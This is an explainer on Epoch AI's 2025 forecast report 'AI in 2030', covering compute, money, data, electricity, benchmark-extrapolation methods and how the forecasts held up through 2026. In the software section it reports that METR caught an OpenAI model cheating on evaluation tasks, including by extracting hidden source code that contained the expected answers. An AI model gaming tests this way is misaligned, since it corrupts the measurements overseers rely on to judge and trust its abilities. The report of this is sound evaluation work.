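# Epoch AI's 2025 report "What will AI look like in 2030?"

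## What is the report, and how does it make its forecasts?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is a 119-page forecast of how artificial intelligence will develop up to 2030 if recent trends continue. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that collects data on the AI industry, including how much computing power companies use, how much they spend, and how well their systems score on tests. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, which Epoch published on 16 September 2025. The report lists no individual author, but Leonardo Fabbri (2025) credits David Owen of Epoch in *AI in 2030 #56*, a newsletter issue about the report.

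The first half of the report covers the computing power, investment, data, chips and electricity that go into AI. The second half covers what AI will be able to do, mostly in scientific research, and looks at software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. The report's main forecast is that the largest AI models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the computing power of the largest in 2025, on clusters of chips that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch also expects that by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs.

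An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer's computers process huge amounts of data and adjust those numbers until the model does its task well. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run the finished model. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time, and are usually among those with the most training compute. *Scaling* means improving AI by using more compute, along with the data, chips, power and money this needs. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

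### From computing power to capabilities

Epoch starts from the premise that compute drives progress. Its evidence includes GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, where models with more training compute tend to score higher. Across many models, the correlation has an R² of 0.45, meaning that a little under half of the variation in scores goes along with variation in compute. The relationship is real but looser than Epoch's phrase "the key to AI progress" might suggest. Newer models also tend to have better algorithms and data, which may account for some of that 45%. Epoch points out that the link is tighter when a single company scales up one design and changes nothing else.

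By 2025 journalists were reporting that scaling had "hit a wall", a phrase that covers several claims, which Epoch considers separately. The strongest is that scaling laws have broken down. These laws are measured relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and Epoch found little public evidence that they have failed. A weaker claim is that the laws still hold but better prediction no longer brings useful skills. Against this, Epoch cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with more compute than GPT-4. It scored about 20% higher on the GPQA benchmark than another predecessor, GPT-4o, when the usual gain had been 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that scaling still improves skills. Epoch does accept that scaling is becoming harder to fund and power.

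The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch assumes this growth will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to change. This method, trend extrapolation, is a common baseline in forecasting. According to Epoch, extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the compute used in the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases 1,024 times over five years, which is the source of the headline 1,000x. That figure is at the low end of Epoch's range, because fivefold growth would give 3,125x. Threefold growth would give only 243x, so the 2030 estimates for threefold and fivefold annual growth differ by more than a factor of ten.

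Epoch expects the largest training runs of 2030 to take about 10^29 FLOP. The biggest AI cluster of 2020 could perform roughly 10^18 operations a second, so such a run would have taken it about 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. To illustrate what this increase in scale might mean, Epoch compares it to the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023).

Epoch links compute to capabilities through a pattern in benchmark scores. Once models start to beat random guessing on a benchmark, further scaling usually raises the score fairly predictably. It is hard to say how much more compute models need to reach that point. To forecast scores, Epoch fits S-shaped curves to past results against calendar time, without using compute as an input. It treats growth in compute as a reason to expect those curves to continue.

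Finally, capable AI should earn money, and the prospect of earnings should persuade investors to pay for more compute, which should in turn make AI more capable. Fabbri describes this loop as "capex buys capability, capability buys revenue", where capex means capital spending on things like data centres.

The argument would be circular if Epoch offered the loop as proof that investment will grow, because the loop begins with growing investment. Read more charitably, the loop describes a sequence in time, in which this year's models earn the revenue that pays for next year's. Each turn depends on facts that outsiders can check, such as AI companies' sales and the clusters already on order. The loop therefore shows that the forecasts are consistent with one another and don't require anyone to behave strangely, but it doesn't show that they will come true.

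The report's forecasts assume that exponential growth continues, which Epoch calls likely without giving a percentage. Epoch bases that judgement on a case-by-case look at money, chips, power and data, and names investment as the largest uncertainty. If models disappointed, they would bring in less revenue, which would buy less compute and slow the next models. The separate forecasts could then all fail together, so they aren't independent support for one another.

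### What about algorithms and data?

Epoch answers two objections to its focus on compute. The first is that better algorithms matter more. Epoch draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make use of more computation win in the long run. Epoch's examples include the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made it practical to train on far more data with far more chips. Epoch adds that researchers seem to need large amounts of compute to find and test new algorithms. If so, compute and algorithmic progress rise together, and compute remains a fair guide to both.

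Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024 and brought sudden jumps on several benchmarks. Their developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It is hard to say whether the jumps came from scaling or from a new idea. Epoch argues that they came from scaling, because many researchers had foreseen the need for something like this, the method worked only once models were large enough, and it too improves with more compute. But Epoch concedes that such breakthroughs are "inherently hard to predict", and that AI could advance faster than it forecasts if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

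Later evidence makes that concession look important. In April 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry of Epoch reported strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated and that reasoning models drove the change, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. A new method can evidently change the capability trend. Compute may still be what makes such methods possible, but its steady growth doesn't guarantee that capabilities will improve at a steady rate.

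The other objection is that data matters more than compute, since a model can learn only from its training data. Epoch replies that compute is currently the scarcer input for general-purpose language models, because public text and other material such as images and video should last for at least a few more years. It also expects developers to use compute to generate data. A reasoning model can produce many attempted solutions to a problem, and developers can then train on the ones that pass a check. This works best where checking is easy, as with software that can be run against tests. Epoch grants that particular fields can still run short of data, especially where new data requires new laboratory experiments.

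### What kind of forecast is it?

Epoch describes its forecast as a "minimal baseline", meaning the tasks at which AI should keep improving if scaling continues. The forecast draws on three sources of evidence. The first is benchmarks, which provide the trend lines. The second is present use, which shows whether people already find AI useful at work. Programmers pay for coding assistants, for example, which is good evidence that such tools help but doesn't show much about when an AI agent could do the whole job alone. The third is experts in each field, who describe how they think AI will change their work and what might get in the way. Epoch combines the three by judgement rather than by formula and writes a description for each field.

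The report's "minimal" baseline is cautious in that it leaves out anything on which AI had shown no measurable progress by 2025. For example, Epoch thought it plausible that AI would autonomously prove a substantive new theorem before 2030, but could not forecast this by extrapolation. Epoch acknowledges that the baseline could also be too high, because a benchmark may represent real work badly or developers may have tuned their models to it. It thinks such tuning matters less for trends over several years than for comparing two models today, because developers also overfitted to older benchmarks and real abilities still rose. That is reasonable, but it is better evidence that abilities will keep rising than that they will reach particular levels by the forecast dates.

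Epoch does not forecast a date for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. It gives two reasons. Existing benchmarks may miss the tasks that are hardest for AI, so a model could solve all of them and still fall short. And AI in 2025 had weaknesses that more compute might or might not fix, including confident false statements, unreliable reasoning and difficulty using very long documents. The forecasts also leave out the possibility that AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own development, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Epoch finds this "difficult to rule out" and lists it as one way progress could be faster than projected.

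Epoch's single baseline forecast provides clear numbers to check but little help in thinking about the alternatives. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* instead presents five scenarios, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. Epoch's forecast corresponds to the group in which progress continues.

Epoch discusses risks in one paragraph near the end of the report. It mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons, agents that pursue goals with little supervision, lost jobs, and political tension over chips and power, but says that it has not examined such risks, apart from estimating carbon emissions. It also takes no position on regulation. Epoch calls the obstacles to scaling surmountable, meaning that companies could overcome them, but it does not address whether they should.

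### Does it matter who paid?

Google DeepMind develops frontier models and its parent company spends heavily on AI infrastructure, so DeepMind has an obvious interest in people believing that scaling will keep working. Epoch discloses on the cover that DeepMind commissioned the report, and adds that the conclusions are the authors' own and don't necessarily reflect DeepMind's position.

The size of the payment is not public. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists a "Joint report" with Google DeepMind in 2024/25, without a title or sum. This may be *AI in 2030*, or it may be "Rosetta Stone", a separate collaboration on combining scores from many benchmarks, which Epoch mentions in its *Epoch impact report 2025*. Epoch did further work with DeepMind in 2025 and 2026. Epoch says it relies mainly on donations and grants. The largest sums it lists come from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving,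 including $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it, like the report's sponsor, gains when spending on AI grows.

None of this is evidence that DeepMind changed any of the report's numbers. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence, among other things, before taking on a partner. It had already published a similar analysis of scaling in 2024. The newsletter announcing the report (Epoch AI, 2025) also listed an article on why growth in compute might slow down.

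A sponsor's influence seems more plausible in the choice of subject. Science is a DeepMind speciality, and several of the successes Epoch describes are DeepMind systems, such as AlphaFold for protein structures and GenCast for weather. Epoch also sorts AI's opportunities in science under five headings (knowledge, data, experiments, models and solutions) taken from *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay DeepMind published. Epoch has its own reasons for focusing on science: the field has plenty of benchmarks, its results are valuable, and researchers adopt new tools quickly. Still, two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had argued earlier in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from broad automation rather than research. The report discusses their argument but still focuses on science.

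Epoch had particular reason to be open about its sponsor. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch was contractually barred from disclosing this until OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised (Fortune, 2025), and Epoch promised in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* to disclose sponsors from then on. It kept that promise by disclosing DeepMind's sponsorship of this report. But Epoch also uses FrontierMath as one of the main benchmarks in the report's mathematics chapter, without mentioning there that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark, owns the 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but a 50-problem holdout set.

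## Can computing power, money, data and electricity keep growing until 2030?

Spending, chip capacity and electricity use all grew at least as fast as Epoch had projected up to the end of 2026, although the largest known training runs grew more slowly. Keeping up the same growth gets harder from around 2028, because a few AI companies would then need most of the world's AI chips, or total investment would have to rise far beyond its present level.

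Epoch AI measures a past growth rate for each input and extends most of them to 2030:

| Input | Past or projected growth per year | 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run | 4–5x | 10^29 FLOP |
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9x | $100–200 billion |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | about 3x | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Text used to train a language model | 2.7x | public text possibly used up |
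| Installed capacity of AI chips | 2.3x | none given |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1x | about 10 gigawatts (GW) |
| Electricity for all AI | 1.6x | 1.2% of world demand |

### Training compute

Since 2018, most of the growth in training compute has come from running more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and better chips. Epoch AI doubts that runs will get much longer than the current two months or so, because a rival who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can overtake a developer who trains for too long. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 from 4–5x a year to roughly 2.5–3x unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

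Epoch's two headline figures for 2030 don't quite agree, as 10^29 FLOP is a more cautious forecast than 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. The largest known training run when the report came out was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By this reference's own calculation, 1,000 times that is 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Reaching 10^29 FLOP would take only a 200-fold increase, or growth of 2.9x a year for five years. A 1,000-fold increase leads to 10^29 only from a starting point of 10^26, and xAI's previous model, Grok-3, had already passed that level in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

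Known runs have fallen behind the trend since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh (2026), *AI*. That is about twice the compute of Grok 4, which was released 14 months earlier, while the trend implied at least a fivefold increase. Vladimir Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest runs of 2026 used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The size of the gap is uncertain because developers publish few training compute figures and may have bigger models they haven't released. Reaching 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 from GPT-6 Astra's level would require growth of about 3x a year.

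The hardware for a training run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030 looks attainable. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so two months at that site would provide roughly 10^28, and computing power would have to grow another tenfold over the following three years. The record for computing power at a single data centre has lately grown faster than that, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* mentions plans for 400,000.

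### Has scaling "hit a wall"?

Epoch grants that money, good text, power and chips are getting harder to find, but thinks none of these shortages will clearly stop the trend before 2030. Besides the claims about scaling laws and useful skills discussed earlier, it considers another argument for a "wall", that reasoning models have made bigger training runs pointless because a company can now get better answers by letting a model work longer.

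That version looked plausible in 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes partly to market pressure to release quickly. xAI, by contrast, used more data than anyone had before in Grok 4's pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that it lacked its rivals' improvements in algorithms. Epoch predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra did.

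Epoch expects companies to keep using similar amounts of compute for training and inference, because more training can reduce the inference needed for the same work. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training, and that ten times the training would let its model do the same work with a tenth of the inference. The company could then use 10 units on each and get the same output with 20 units instead of 101. In the figures Epoch found, inference accounts for 60–80% of the total. OpenAI may have devoted a larger share to research in 2025, when its projected spending on compute for research and development was about $9 billion, out of a reported $16 billion for all its cloud compute. The $9 billion includes experiments as well as final training runs.

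*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, questions how long training will remain good value. Ord estimates that companies must use 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, to get the same gain as from 100 times more inference compute. The evidence in the essay version, *How well does RL scale?*, comes from OpenAI's charts of its o1 and o3 models' scores on AIME, a difficult US high-school mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase, and the chart that includes o3 shows much the same slope. Companies could afford such increases at first because they started from tiny amounts. Ord argues that they soon won't be able to, and that most further gains from this method will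 have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

One exam and two models from one company are weak evidence for a general exchange rate, and newer training methods may be more efficient. If Ord is right, that affects Epoch's forecast of training compute more than its forecast of capabilities. Companies could still improve models through pretraining, and inference is getting cheaper. Epoch finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Companies facing Ord's exchange rate would probably shift compute towards inference, and the largest training runs would grow more slowly while AI products kept improving.

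### How much of the world's AI hardware can one run use?

Epoch expects installed capacity, meaning all the AI chips in operation, to grow only about half as fast as the largest training runs. Epoch explains in a footnote that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, so runs have room to grow faster than total capacity. It does not calculate what that share would be by 2030. By this reference's calculation, if runs grow 4x a year and capacity 2.3x, one run will need about 40% of the world's AI chips after five years. If runs grow 5x a year, it will need about 120%, which is impossible. Both results assume that runs stay the same length, as Epoch expects.

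Capacity has grown faster than 2.3x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the chip that Epoch uses as a standard unit. If capacity kept tripling each year, the 2030 run would need roughly 10–30% of it. At the latest growth rate of 2.6x a year, it would need about 20–65%. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, during the boom that followed ChatGPT.

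OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and products together. A single training run that used 20% or more would require compute to be far more concentrated than it is today. There are signs that this concentration is happening. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year from 2023 to 2025, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that the two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the industry. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five.

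After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch calculates that to keep up 4x growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, a much more guarded view than it took in *AI in 2030*.

Nesov's figures already include a slowdown, from growth of nearly 4x a year to 2.2x. The largest pretraining run grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, to 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and then only 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, to 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. Some slowdown is hard to avoid once spending nears the most that companies can raise, because a fixed budget buys more compute only as chips get cheaper, and performance per dollar has improved just 1.3x a year. Epoch replies that this wouldn't stop progress, because companies that spend the same amount each year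 still add chips to the ones they have and can go on training better models.

Nesov's projection still passes 10^29 FLOP in about 2030. Training compute could therefore grow more slowly after 2028 and still reach Epoch's FLOP figure, but it probably wouldn't reach 1,000 times the compute of Grok 4.

### Money

Epoch puts the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 at more than $100 billion in its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, and at $200 billion in the full report, close to 1% of US GDP in 2025. Investors could lose interest before then. Epoch replies that AI companies' revenue was growing about 3x a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and that companies had already planned the clusters needed up to 2028. Judging by Nvidia's share price, investors also expected its revenue to reach about $200 billion a year. Whether such spending is justified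 depends on how much work AI can automate.

Epoch's May 2025 projections for 2030 gave a wider range, from $30 billion if AI progress disappointed to $1 trillion if investors came to expect widespread automation, with $200 billion in the middle. The low case is already out of date, because Epoch's 2026 figures put the capital cost of one data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. That figure includes the buildings, which the $30 billion did not, but it was reached four years early.

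Nvidia has also gone well past $200 billion in annual revenue. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, an annual rate of about $460 billion. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that even this would not meet demand. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending was growing 4x a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total.

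All these sums are costs to someone in the AI industry, so they show that companies are willing to invest, but not that the investment will pay off. Revenue is a better test of that, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, far ahead of Epoch's 3x trend. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4x a year after first reaching $1 billion, according to Epoch AI, but The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend, and if OpenAI's revenue only doubled each year from here, it would still pass $200 billion by the end of 2028.

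The source of the money is changing too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending by five hyperscalers would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building, which would give lenders and shareholders more chances to stop the expansion.

### Data

Epoch estimates that the supply of public text written by people is between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. It thinks developers could use all of it before 2030, and possibly before 2027. They will run out sooner if they "overtrain", which means training a small model on more text than is efficient to get a model that is cheap to run.

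Epoch expects developers to turn to other data. Images, video and audio might enlarge the public supply tenfold or more, but it is unclear how much they improve the skills that customers pay for. Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, looks more promising. Epoch cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason using only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems with checkable answers. By that estimate, the model generated trillions of tokens of attempted solutions to those problems. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or some 36 trillion a year, so quantity is not a problem. Quality might be, because a model tends to generate text that resembles what it has already learned, and Epoch concedes that important abilities may lie outside that range.

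Nesov expects the shortage to begin in 2027, and estimates that a model sized for the compute available in 2028 will have less than a quarter of the text it could use, and one in 2031 about a fifteenth. Developers can compensate by training on the same text several times and making their models bigger, but the extra compute then achieves less. Nesov guesses that the 2028 model will perform as if it had about 20 times the pretraining compute of the 2026 model. With enough text, more compute and a better design would have made that 30 times. A commenter objected that outsiders don't know how much data the companies hold, since the companies may have collected a lot of video and code from users.

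So a data shortage seems more likely to reduce how much extra compute improves AI than to stop compute from growing. In that case, the forecast of 10^29 FLOP could quite easily still be right, but the forecasts of what AI will be able to do with that much compute are more likely to be wrong.

### Electricity and emissions

The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 100 megawatts, and very few power plants produce the 10 gigawatts that Epoch projects for 2030. Epoch says developers can split a run between several data centres, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model, and can add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with gas generators that don't need a grid connection. But it accepts that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by 2030. Epoch had already lowered the investment assumptions in its May 2025 projections because the first version implied unreasonably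 high power demand in 2030.

By 2026 the New Carlisle data centre had a capacity of about 1.1 GW. OpenAI's total data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A 10 GW training run in 2030 would need about as much power as OpenAI expects to have in total in 2027, which is a lot for one model but no longer seems absurd.

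Epoch projects that AI's total electricity use will cause 0.03% to 0.3% of the world's carbon emissions in 2030. The low figure assumes that data centres run on solar power, and the high figure assumes that they use the average mix on the world's grids. Epoch considers the high figure closer to the likely outcome. For comparison, commercial flights are on course to cause 2.5%.

The calculation behind these percentages contains two errors. Epoch starts with 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023, doubles it every year and gets 640 TWh "by 2030", or 2.4% of world electricity. By this reference's calculation, six doublings give 640 TWh in 2029, and a seventh gives 1,280 TWh in 2030, nearly 5% of world electricity. Epoch then gives emissions of 124 million tonnes at the grid average of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but that is what 310 TWh would produce. The emissions figure fits the slower case in the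 table above, in which electricity use grows 1.6x a year and reaches 1.2% of the total. At the same grid average, 640 TWh would produce 256 million tonnes, about 0.7% of the world's emissions, and 1,280 TWh would produce 512 million tonnes, about 1.3%.

Actual electricity use is nearer the faster case. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 GW, which is at least 88 TWh a year if they run nonstop. The faster case, in which use doubles every year from 2023, gives 80 TWh for 2026, and the slower case gives about 43 TWh. By July, Epoch was describing the total as tens of gigawatts. The slower case's 310 TWh in 2030 is equivalent to a constant 35 GW worldwide, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects 20–30 GW in the United States alone by late 2027. If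 data centres use average grid power, AI's share of emissions in 2030 could well be around 1% rather than 0.3%. Epoch counts only the electricity, so making the chips and constructing the buildings would add to that.

Epoch also argues that AI could prevent more emissions than it causes, for example by forecasting supply and demand so that power grids can take more wind and solar energy. It says this depends heavily on how people use AI. It argues that wider energy policy matters more than AI's electricity demand. Renewables are on course to supply 46% of the world's electricity in 2030 and could reach 60% with a faster transition. That difference of 14 percentage points is about 12 times AI's projected 1.2% share, but only about three times AI's share if that share is nearly 5%.

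## What did the report expect AI to be able to do, and how do the forecasts compare with results so far?

By the end of 2026, AI had advanced faster in software and mathematics than Epoch projected. The comparison is clearest in those two fields. It is too early to judge the forecasts for molecular biology, most of which run to 2030, or those for weather, which have no dates.

### From scores to dates

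Epoch chooses benchmarks relevant to work in a field and gathers scores from leaderboards and model announcements. It keeps a score only if the model was plausibly the best on that benchmark when the model was released. It then rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. On a test where guessing earns 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

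Next, Epoch fits a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the rescaled scores over time. Epoch AI describes the curve only in words, but its standard form is:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here S is the rescaled score, t is the date, t₀ is the date when the curve passes 0.5, and k is its steepness. The equation is equivalent to ln(S / (1 − S)) = k(t − t₀), which is a straight line. Suppose the best score rises from 20% to 70% in one year. The left-hand side goes from −1.39 to 0.85, so k is about 2.2 a year. The curve then takes 11 months to go from 70% to 95%, or 20 months to go from 70% to 99%. It never reaches 100%, so the date when a benchmark is "solved" depends on how high a score counts as solving it.

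Epoch draws a 90% prediction interval around the curve. If the model is right, the interval should contain nine in ten future scores. It is roughly S(t) ± 1.645 × √(σ² + v(t)), where σ² measures how far past scores scatter around the curve and v(t) measures the uncertainty in the fitted curve at that date. Epoch assumes that the scatter follows a normal distribution, and warns that the interval understates the true uncertainty. One reason is that Epoch treats k as constant, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that a new training method steepens the curve.

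The date is the only input, so the projected scores would stay the same even if training compute grew more slowly. Epoch also doesn't correct for errors in benchmark answer keys, which would keep even a perfect model's score below 100%. It expected this to matter little because most scores in 2025 were well below that limit, but the errors matter more as scores approach it. The method can't forecast progress on tasks where every model still scores zero, because there is no trend to extend.

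| Field | Epoch's forecast in 2025 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench solved in 2026 | Models often complete much longer coding tasks |
| Software | RE-Bench solved in 2027 | Models usually match skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks |
| Software | Length of task AI can do grows 3.3x a year (past trend) | About 10x a year |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath solved as early as 2027 | 97.6% on the hardest tier |
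| Mathematics | Autonomous proof of a substantive result "plausible" before 2030 | Happened in May 2026 |
| Molecular biology | PoseBusters solved in a few years, ProtocolQA by 2030 | Not yet due |
| Weather | Better calibration and forecasts of rare events | No date to check |

### Software

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems that programmers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Automated tests check whether the AI's fix for each problem works. The best models scored about 70% when Epoch wrote the report. Almost all the problems involve changing only one or two files, so a perfect score would show that AI can make small repairs, but not that it can run a software project.

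RE-Bench is harder, with tasks that resemble the take-home tests companies give to research engineers and take a person about eight hours. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so Epoch set 100% at the low end of the estimates. Setting it higher would have moved the forecast later, though Epoch thought the effect would be small.

Epoch also saw steady progress on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, and early progress on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a research paper's results from the paper alone. Epoch said that arguably no benchmark properly covered large, loosely specified projects, such as building a new database.

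Tests of longer tasks suggest that the two forecasts that gave dates were, if anything, too slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch cited METR's earlier finding that time horizons were growing 3.3x a year, or doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported doubling every 3.6 months, or about 10x a year. Public models' time horizons had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. At 3.3x a year, they would have reached only about seven hours.

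A 27-hour horizon is more than three times the length of a RE-Bench task, but a model only has to succeed half the time to reach it. To solve a benchmark, a model has to succeed almost every time.

METR also changed its tasks, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The change was justified because the best models could already do nearly all the old tasks. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would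 take a person instead of timing someone.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the new tasks make it hard to say how close.

Cheating also makes measurement difficult. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. R&D World reported that discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several long tasks and produced an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures for this model robust.

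These uncertainties matter because the time horizon in 2030 is very sensitive to the growth rate. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, growth of 3.3x a year would give a time horizon of about 3,200 hours four years later, or a year and a half of full-time work. Growth of 10x a year would give 270,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. The second figure is hard to take literally, and nobody could check it by timing people on tasks that long.

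Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations already fail. He criticizes *AI 2027* and forecasts based on METR's data, not Epoch's report. He compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks imply task lengths 33 times those OpenAI observed and 41 times those Google observed. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a benchmark task, but a gap this large means that a time horizon in hours shouldn't be read as the length of job an employer can hand over. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

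### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of mathematics problems whose answers are numbers or simple expressions. Epoch tried to make the problems resemble the questions that early-career research mathematicians face. It expected AI to solve the benchmark as early as 2027, and thought such a system would help mathematicians check calculations, test conjectures and formalise proofs (write them in a language that a computer can check).

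AI reached this level slightly earlier than forecast. When the fourth and hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and at the start of 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10%. Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on a revised version of the fourth, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth tier and Epoch declared the tier saturated, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported.

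Epoch warned that FrontierMath might overstate mathematical ability, because a model can sometimes find a numerical answer by brute force, without the reasoning that a proof requires. OpenAI also has access to many of the solutions, but that can't explain the whole rise in scores, since Anthropic's model did nearly as well.

The bigger surprise was in mathematical research. Epoch had left proving substantive new theorems out of its baseline because AI had shown little progress at doing so on its own. The mathematicians it quoted disagreed widely about the timing. Fields medalist Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years.

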